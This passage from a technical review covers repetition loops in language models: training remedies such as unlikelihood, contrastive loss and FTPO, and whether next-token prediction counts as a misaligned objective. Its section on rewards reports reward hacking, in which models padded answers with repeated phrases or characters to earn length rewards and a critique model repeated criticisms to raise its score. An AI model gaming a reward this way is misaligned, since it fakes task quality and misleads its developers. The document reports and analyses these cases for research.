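| Likelihood | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood, both versions | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 | 25.95 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 5.24% | 0.74 | 25.84 |
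| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but the trained model's text often had little to do with the prompt. Human judges preferred text from the DITTO-trained model 65% of the time. DITTO also improved perplexity, and Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because it teaches the model to tell useful from useless context.

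Unlikelihood training can also overcorrect. Under nucleus sampling, the likelihood model repeated 1.4% of its four-token spans, close to the human rate of 1.1%. DITTO lowered this to 0.98%, but the combined unlikelihood model repeated only 0.08%. A method tuned to reduce repetition in greedy decoding can therefore make sampled text less repetitive than human writing.

### Contrasting the right word with earlier words

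The unlikelihood penalty can even raise the score of a word it is supposed to suppress. Suppose that one unwanted word has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.05. With α = 1, the push against the first is so strong that the second one's score rises. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, propose a contrastive token loss that avoids this:

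log(1 + Σ exp(u_c − u_x))

Here u_x is the score of the author's next word, and the sum covers the 60 preceding tokens except those that match it, counting each occurrence separately. The loss falls as the score of the author's word rises relative to the scores of the earlier tokens, and it doesn't directly change the scores of unrelated words. Jiang and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary likelihood loss.

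Jiang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 further on Wikipedia with each method. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-token spans was 50.9% with likelihood training, 14.4% with combined unlikelihood and 0.8% with the contrastive loss, compared with 1.1% in human text. This comparison may overstate the advantage of the contrastive loss, because they lowered the learning rate for unlikelihood training. At the usual rate, the model often wrote the same token many times in a row. Welleck and colleagues had reached 4.2% with GPT-2 and unlikelihood training.

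The contrastive loss also made the model much worse at predicting short passages, which the main perplexity figure, measured on passages of 512 tokens, doesn't show. That figure rose only from 18.01 to 18.72, but on passages of 50 tokens perplexity rose from 25.95 to 64.01. Jiang and colleagues point to the difference in length between training and test passages. That can't be the whole explanation, because combined unlikelihood raised perplexity on the short passages only to 27.41.

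Less repetition didn't guarantee sensible text. In one example, the contrastive model continued a biography set in the eighth century by having Henry VIII approve a building project in 758. After the researchers removed highly repetitive examples, human judges preferred human writing to the model's text 67% of the time. The model also still looped occasionally.

### Rewarding text that does not repeat

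Unlikelihood training needs a list of unwanted tokens at each position. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, replace the list with a score for the whole text. The model continues a batch of passages by greedy decoding, and each continuation receives the reward

R = 1 − seq-rep-4

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning raises the probability of continuations with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others. For example, if two continuations have seq-rep-4 scores of 0.4 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.9, so the second becomes more likely.

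Lagutin and colleagues alternated these updates with likelihood and unlikelihood training, since the reward doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. For the smallest GPT-2, adding the reward to unlikelihood training cut greedy seq-rep-4 from 0.056 to between 0.005 and 0.009, depending on the settings, while perplexity stayed about the same. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, the reward made almost no difference, because unlikelihood training had already brought seq-rep-4 down to 0.006.

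They also tried giving each token its own reward, according to whether it began a new span or repeated an old one, but a single reward for the whole text worked better.

### Changing the token that starts a loop

Reasoning models made these methods relevant again, because further training on good examples doesn't reliably stop them from looping. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) reports how often a small reasoning model's responses looped after each stage of training. The share was 15.74% before supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, and 14.98% afterwards.

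The developers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a chosen response over a rejected one. For each prompt, the model produced five sampled responses and one greedy response. If any looped, the developers used a looping one as the rejected response, even if an automatic judge had given it a good score. The loop rate fell to 4.32%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated spans then lowered it to 0.36%.

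A newer method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains on one position instead of a whole response. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Antislop* to suppress phrases that a model overuses across many texts. Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" in stories about 85,000 times as often as people do. Each training example contains the text up to the unwanted phrase, the phrase's first token, and several reasonable alternatives to that token.

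If z_r is the score of the rejected token and z_c the score of an alternative, the main part of the loss is the average over the alternatives of

w_c · log(1 + exp(ε − (z_c − z_r)))

The weight w_c shrinks to zero as the gap between the scores approaches ε. With ε = 2, training stops widening the gap once an alternative is about seven times as probable as the rejected token. Two further terms penalize changes from the original model's scores. They let the scores of the rejected and alternative tokens change somewhat but keep the scores of all other tokens nearly fixed.

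When Paech and colleagues trained Gemma to avoid 8,000 words and phrases, FTPO, with these limits, left its score for long stories roughly unchanged, at 52.3 compared with 51.3 before. DPO on the same examples lowered it to 26.9. The damage included severe repetition, so careless training against overused phrases can create a worse kind of repetition.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the method to loops, in a procedure the company calls Antidoom. The developers generate text at low temperature and look for a passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. They mark the first token of the first repeat as rejected and use up to 20 other tokens that were plausible under the model at that position as alternatives.

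In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the token that most often started loops was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". The developers sample such tokens less often for training because suppressing them too strongly damages reasoning. Antidoom cut this model's loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4%, and cut Qwen3.5-4B's rate from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding.

Both models also scored higher on reasoning tests. Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to the reduction in loops, arguing that the training examples teach no mathematics or programming. This explanation is plausible and fits the temperature results. After Antidoom, the models did best close to greedy decoding and worse near a temperature of 1, so a higher temperature may have helped these models mostly by reducing loops.

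The procedure can also create new loops if training continues too long, so the developers stop when only 35% of the alternatives beat the rejected token. Even then, suppressing one set of loop-starting tokens can let others start loops. A second round of Antidoom, using examples from the newly trained model, reduces these new loops too.

*Jais 3* (2026) describes the largest application so far, which covered six Arabic-centred models with up to 375 billion parameters. The developers collected loops from each model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on about 11,000 examples. They then tested every stage on 3,061 new prompts, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with a limit of 22,000 tokens.

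| Model size (parameters) | After supervised fine-tuning | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning had made all six models loop more, raising the average looping rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. FTPO then brought the average below 8.2%. It also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Arabic tests by about two points.

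The same program found the loops used for training and counted loops in the test. It detects only text that repeats exactly, with a repeating unit of at most 1,024 characters. If a model learned to reword each round of a circular argument, the program would miss the repetition, so the figures don't measure how much circular reasoning remains.

### Rewards that encourage repetition

Most of the loop penalties above are applied alongside likelihood training or after it. Reinforcement learning can replace likelihood with a reward for whatever the developers want, but the model may learn to earn that reward by repeating itself.

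Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found that when they rewarded only correct answers, the model's responses grew until they reached the length limit, and accuracy fell. They therefore designed a reward that also depended on length. It rewarded correct responses more if they were shorter and penalized wrong responses less if they were longer, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was stuck.

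The reward followed a cosine curve between its values for the shortest and longest responses. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points at zero length and falls to zero just below the length limit. The penalty would then be 8.5 points a quarter of the way to the limit and 1.5 points three-quarters of the way. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore reduce its penalty by 7 points by adding any text that extends its answer from the first length to the second.

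With enough training, the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches. Yeo and colleagues reduced the repetition by penalizing repeated spans. The penalty worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response.

Other developers had the same problem. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model that increased its length reward by repeating phrases, until its developers penalized repeated three-word spans. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), models that answered questions about charts sometimes filled the required length with line breaks or other repeated characters. The researchers warn that a model may never recover from this, because the padding maximizes the reward, so they increased the length requirement in steps.

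Repetition can also raise a reward that isn't explicitly based on length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to criticize answers and rewarded it when its criticisms resembled human ones. Late in training, the model began repeating the same criticism. The reward for the criticisms rose, while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The researchers then had the comparison program check for repeated arguments before comparing the criticisms.

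A length reward doesn't always cause padding. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematics by rewarding format and length, without checking the answers. Repetition was high at first, mainly because the model wrote the answer marker many times in a row, but it fell within 15 training steps and stayed low. A model rewarded for correct answers showed the same early fall.

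*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. The model's repetition score was 11.51 before this training. A rubric-based reward raised it to 13.58, while a method that compared pairs of responses and used a curriculum lowered it to 7.52. The paper suggests that models repeat themselves when the judge doesn't detect redundant wording. Because the second method combined pairwise comparison with a curriculum, the result can't show which of them reduced repetition.

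Developers can also build the penalty into the reward from the start. For tasks with explicit instructions, *Jais 3* rewards the share of instructions that a response follows and subtracts up to 0.4 for repetition. Severe repetition caps the reward at −0.5. The penalty doesn't apply to text that the user asked the model to repeat, an exception that decoding penalties generally can't make.

### From remedy to cause

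Welleck and colleagues concluded that the likelihood objective was a primary cause of degeneration, because text improved when they changed it. But the improvement doesn't by itself show that the objective was at fault. In the diary example, a perfect model writes "sunny" forever under greedy decoding. Training it with a penalty on repeated spans could end the loop by lowering the probability of sun after a run of sunny days. But the fault was in the decoding rule, and the penalty would make the model's correct probabilities wrong.

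By the same reasoning, other remedies would imply different causes. Pure sampling almost eliminated GPT-2's loops without retraining, and Guan and Huang nearly eliminated them by changing the training text. Both remedies kept the likelihood loss. Li and colleagues interpret the success of unlikelihood training as evidence about repetition in the training text.

Training can also reduce repetition without removing the mechanism that sustains a loop. Xu and colleagues put repeated sentences into the context of models trained with unlikelihood, and each copy still made the next more probable. DITTO reversed this effect, but its greedy output contained more repeated spans than the combined unlikelihood model's did. Unlikelihood training may work mainly by preventing the first repeat, which is what FTPO is designed to do.

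The results do support a narrower criticism, that the likelihood objective can give nearly the same score to models that repeat very different amounts. The model trained with sequence-level unlikelihood had a perplexity of 25.42, compared with 25.64 for the ordinary model, but less than a third of the repetition under greedy decoding. This criticism doesn't depend on what causes the loops to start.

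Sequence-level unlikelihood training both penalizes repetition and trains the model on its own text, so it is harder to tell which of the two made the difference. Training the model on its own text could have helped by reducing exposure bias. A fairer test would train a second model on its own continuations for the same number of updates, but penalize something unrelated to repetition, and then compare how often the two models loop.

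## Is the training objective at fault?

Welleck and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "the likelihood objective itself is at fault" for dull and repetitive text. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have since used next-word prediction as an example of an objective that differs from what people want. For loops to support that view, an argument like this one has to work:

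1. Maximum-likelihood training produces models that loop.
2. Nobody wants the loops.
3. The decoding rule, the training text and imperfect learning do not explain the loops.
4. So the likelihood objective differs from what people intend.

Likelihood-trained models do produce repetition loops, at least under greedy decoding, and nobody wants these loops because they have no purpose by definition. The weak point in the case against the training objective is the claim that nothing else explains them.

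### Other explanations

Several of the experiments described earlier changed one part of the process and left most of the rest alone:

| What differed | What stayed the same | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding or pure sampling | GPT-2 Large | 73.66% or 0.22% of texts |
| Random Wikipedia sentences, with or without nearby repeated words | Likelihood loss, greedy decoding | 96.04% or 1.67% of texts |
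| A student model or its teacher | AIME problems, greedy decoding | 30% or 4% of responses |
| Likelihood alone or with sequence-level unlikelihood | Wikipedia text, greedy decoding | seq-rep-4 of 0.442 or 0.137 |

The figures come from Holtzman and colleagues, Guan and Huang, Pipis and colleagues, and Welleck and colleagues, in that order. The studies use different measures, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. But each rival explanation accounts for some loops, so the premise that none of them does is false.

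The table also shows why argument by elimination works poorly here. Loops apparently need several conditions at once, and removing any one of them reduces repetition. Even with the same model and loss, changing the training text can greatly affect how much the model repeats itself. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, its output had a rep-2 of 15.1% with Alpaca alone, 54.1% with their Wikipedia instructions alone, and 41.6% with a mixture of the two.

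Exposure bias is a problem of imperfect learning, because it only magnifies errors the model already makes. If copying circuits cause the repetition, the objective may still be at fault or may not be, because training produced those circuits.

The argument therefore fails, although its conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

### Would a perfect learner loop?

A model that reached the minimum of the likelihood loss would have probabilities that match the training distribution exactly. Whether it would still loop depends on the decoding rule and on what the context already contains. If it would, more data and larger networks can't fully fix repetition.

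With pure sampling and an ordinary prompt, the model would loop only as often as its training text does, which is almost never for Wikipedia. If it reproduced loops from spam pages, the training text would be at fault.

A perfect model of English might loop under greedy decoding, as a perfect model of the biased coin does. Nobody knows whether it would, but it could start looping when a predictable opening came up twice. In the earlier example of a writer who very occasionally copies the previous sentence, the chance that the writer is copying reaches 45% after six matching words. Greedy decoding would then finish the copy unless a new sentence with the same opening would almost certainly continue differently.

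In distillation, a student that learned perfectly would loop only as often as its teacher. Based on the looping rates that Pipis and colleagues measured under greedy decoding, perfect learning would have removed about 87% of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops and 60% of OpenThinker3-7B's. Removing the rest would have required changing the decoding rule or the teacher. These percentages assume that the training examples were ordinary samples from the teacher, since filtering would change what the students were supposed to learn.

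If the context already contains a loop, a perfect learner would usually continue it, even under pure sampling. In the Bayesian example, two copies of a line were enough to make a third almost certain. Better learning would make this prediction more accurate, which wouldn't help a user who wants the loop to end. This is the one case where likelihood conflicts with what people want even at the minimum of the training loss. However, a perfect learner under pure sampling would rarely start a loop itself.

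### The claim that likelihood causes repetition

Welleck and colleagues claim in their abstract that the likelihood objective causes the repetition. Their conclusion makes the weaker claim that the objective is "not constrained enough", because two models with the same perplexity can produce very different text.

The best argument for the strong claim concerns learners that don't reach the minimum of their training loss, as no real learner does. Pipis and colleagues analyze a model that can't tell which of five steps forward is right. It minimizes its likelihood loss by splitting probability among the five, which makes going back the most likely single step. They note that this preference for going back can appear in any maximum-likelihood learner, not just a Transformer.

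Now suppose that developers rewarded the same model only for taking the right step. With n indistinguishable steps, its average reward would be

(1/n) Σ qᵢ = (1 − q₀)/n

where qᵢ is the probability of step i and q₀ the probability of going back. The reward is highest when q₀ is zero. The model would still not know the way, but greedy decoding would pick some step forward and be right one time in five. The same ignorance leads to a loop under one objective and to a guess under the other. The reward would be a poor choice in practice, because it would also train away useful backtracking, but it shows that the objective affects what a limited learner does.

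The case against the strong claim starts from Welleck and colleagues' own observation that the model gives too much probability to repetitive sequences, "unlike those from the human training distribution". The likelihood loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the training distribution, so a model with this flaw has failed to reach the objective's minimum.

Their complaint that likelihood gives too little weight to which token ranks first has the same weakness. If a model's top choice is v, the chance that v matches the writer's next token is p(v | context). The best top choice is therefore the token people most often write in that context. A model with exact probabilities already ranks that token first, so no other loss could make its top choices more accurate.

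So the strong claim is false of the distribution the objective targets, but partly true of the models it produces in practice. A model that doesn't reach that target can loop under greedy decoding because likelihood training led it to spread probability over several continuations, when some other objectives would have led it to commit to one.

### The claim that likelihood leaves generation open

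The evidence for the weak claim is better. Welleck and colleagues' ordinary model and the one they trained further with sequence-level unlikelihood were almost indistinguishable on human-written contexts, and very different when they wrote for themselves:

| Measure | Likelihood | Sequence-level unlikelihood | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 25.64 | 25.42 | – |
| Top prediction is correct | 39.5% | 39.9% | – |
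| Top prediction repeats a recent word | 62.7% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| seq-rep-4 under beam search | 0.523 | 0.019 | 0.006 |

Under beam search, the likelihood model repeated itself more than 25 times as much. A developer would not have foreseen this from the top three rows.

The mathematics explains how it can happen. The divergence that likelihood training minimizes is a sum over contexts:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) · KL( p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) )

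Here c runs over every possible context, p(c) is the probability that a human text begins with c, and the term after it is the divergence between the two next-token distributions after c. Suppose one human text in a billion begins with a certain context, and the model predicts very badly there, with a divergence of 5. The mistake adds five billionths to the average loss per text. If no human text begins with that context, the mistake adds nothing, so even a model that minimizes the loss exactly could predict anything there. Greedy decoding and beam search lead models into contexts of this kind.

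Vera Zúñiga's comparison of existing models gives some further support. Pythia often settled on one repeating token, while GPT-Neo rarely did, at every size tested, up to a billion parameters for Pythia and 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. The objective, the text and the size together therefore didn't determine this behaviour. However, the test used a very short context, and Vera Zúñiga didn't match the models for perplexity.

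The weak claim also has limits. The less repetitive model in the table had slightly lower perplexity, so it did score better on the loss, though the extra training may account for that. Any objective that averages over cases will constrain rare cases loosely, including the rewards that developers use in reinforcement learning. Most importantly, a loose constraint allows loops but doesn't explain them. A model that could do anything after an unfamiliar context could just as easily write gibberish. To explain why it repeats itself, we have to add that training rewards copying in ordinary text, that the model also copies in contexts where this does harm, and that the decoding rule then selects the most likely token.

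### Next-word prediction as an example of misalignment

Alignment researchers have mostly argued against likelihood training with evidence other than repetition. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. They describe a "misalignment" between maximizing the likelihood of human-written text and producing text that people judge to be good. One cause they give is that the loss doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. If a model gives the author's word a probability of 0.4, the loss on that word is 0.92, whether the model's most probable word was a harmless synonym, an invented fact, or the start of a loop 30,000 tokens long.

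Stiennon and colleagues also point out that maximizing likelihood trains a model to imitate bad human examples along with good ones, and that the text a model generates differs from the text it saw in training. Perfect learning would remove that difference, but the model would still imitate the bad examples, so only the imitation is a fault in the objective. They mention repetition separately, as a side effect of beam search and similar methods, and so attribute it to the decoding rule.

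Their alternative was to train on people's judgements. People compared pairs of summaries, a second model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximized

R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the predicted quality of summary y for post x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the likelihood-trained model it started from. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the model close to its starting point. The best possible model under this reward gives each summary a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose that 1% of the starting model's summaries are loops, and that each scores 5β lower than the others. The best model would then produce loops about 0.007% of the time. Likelihood training would lower its loss by only 0.01 per text if it removed them altogether.

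The results are better evidence of a badly chosen objective than loops are. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original human-written ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. A model that imitated the human summaries perfectly would win only half the time under pure sampling. On this task people wanted something better than the training text, and better imitation would not have supplied it. A perfect imitator might win more often, though, under a decoding rule that filtered out individual writers' slips. Loops played little part in the comparison. The summaries were under 48 tokens long, and greedy decoding worked better than nucleus sampling or higher temperatures.

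Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests. They call the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They list invented facts, biased or toxic text, and failure to follow instructions as symptoms. Their evaluators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so greater size alone didn't solve the problem.

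That description of the objective combines the likelihood loss with a particular kind of text. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on good answers written by their contractors, and this step also teaches the model to imitate text. Evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter feedback model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of the task, so part of the gap came from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation, and they repaired much of the damage by mixing in likelihood updates on the original training text.

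In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue Zack M. Davis published on the forum LessWrong in 2023, two characters debate what repetition implies for alignment. Simplicia, the more hopeful one, observes that when language models fail to imitate people, as when they get stuck repeating a phrase, they also fail to do anything useful. Doomimir, the pessimist, replies that this shows why alignment is hard, because a model can produce good results on inputs that resemble its training text without absorbing anyone's preferences, and then produce what looks like garbage on other inputs. Simplicia answers that the repetition is "just degenerate", not the competent pursuit of a bad goal.

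The experiments on loops support part of each position. Doomimir is right that good behaviour in familiar contexts guarantees little about unfamiliar ones, as the two models with nearly equal perplexity show. But Simplicia is right about the kind of failure, because a looping model solves fewer problems, and the reasoning models that stopped looping after further training also scored higher. Loops are therefore a poor example of Doomimir's larger worry, which is about systems that remain capable while they pursue something people don't want.

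Likelihood training doesn't reward a model for generating easy text. Looping text is extremely predictable, with a perplexity close to 1, but the loss scores predictions of text that people have already written, so a model can't lower it by generating loops. Models that pad their answers to earn a length reward are different, because reinforcement learning does score what they generate.

### A bad objective or bad learning

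*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines misspecification as a gap between what a designer intended and implemented. The specification includes the training data, the training process and the requirements for unfamiliar inputs. By this definition, most loops result from misspecification, because a designer chose the training text and the loss. The definition is useful for listing possible mistakes but too broad to identify which of them causes loops.

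Earlier work by Christiano and Shah makes a more helpful distinction between defining an objective that captures what developers want and optimizing it. If the objective is badly chosen, even perfect optimization gives the wrong result, but a model can also learn a well-chosen objective badly.

Most repetition from ordinary prompts belongs to the second kind, and the decoding rule makes it worse. The text that models learn to imitate contains almost no loops, and student models loop far more than their teacher models. A loop already under way is the exception, because even a perfect predictor would continue it. Invented facts in the training text and the models that continued a record of wrong sums are clearer cases of a badly chosen objective, because imitating the text more faithfully would preserve the fault.

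An obvious objection is that this distinction excuses the likelihood objective too easily, because no learner can reach its minimum. Doomimir gives an extreme example. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text into a string of fixed length, and it is designed so that nobody can recover the text from the string. Anyone can write a page that lists hashes, each followed by its original text, but predicting each text from its hash would require breaking the function. If developers know that every model will fall short of the minimum, they should judge an objective by how those imperfect models behave.

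That standard is fair, and likelihood does less well by it because a model that can't find the next step hedges and then loops. Pipis and colleagues accept that limited capacity makes some errors inevitable, and even suggest that there may always be problems hard enough to make a model loop, but they doubt that all of today's errors are necessary. One remedy they propose would keep the likelihood loss and add short hints at the points in a teacher's reasoning that the student predicts worst.

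### Predictors used as authors

A defender of likelihood training can reply that the mistake lies in treating a next-token prediction as a decision about what to write. If each day has a 60% chance of sun, a forecaster who says so is doing the job well, but anyone who uses those forecasts to write a weather record with sun every day is misusing them.

The reply is right about greedy decoding and beam search. Holtzman and colleagues note that these methods rely on a model giving higher probability to better text. Likelihood training only trains a model to match how often people write something, and common text need not be good. Ortega and colleagues' work on self-delusion also supports the reply, since their model's predictions went wrong when it treated its own actions as if an informed expert had chosen them.

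Doomimir goes further and says that language models are "predictors, not imitators", because predicting many writers can require abilities that none of them has. Simplicia replies that nobody wanted a general next-token predictor, and that the cross-entropy loss was only a "convenient chisel" for giving a network the behaviour people want. If she is right, developers should judge the loss by the behaviour it produces, and they can use a different one where it produces loops.

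The defence applies less widely than it did in 2019. GPT-2 was trained to predict text, and researchers then used it to write. Developers now train models on example answers so that they will write for users, often with the same likelihood loss. This training step made loops more common in all six Jais 3 models. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, using a prediction objective to train a model to write would itself be a misspecification. The loss function may work well for prediction, but that doesn't justify developers' decision to use it for writing.
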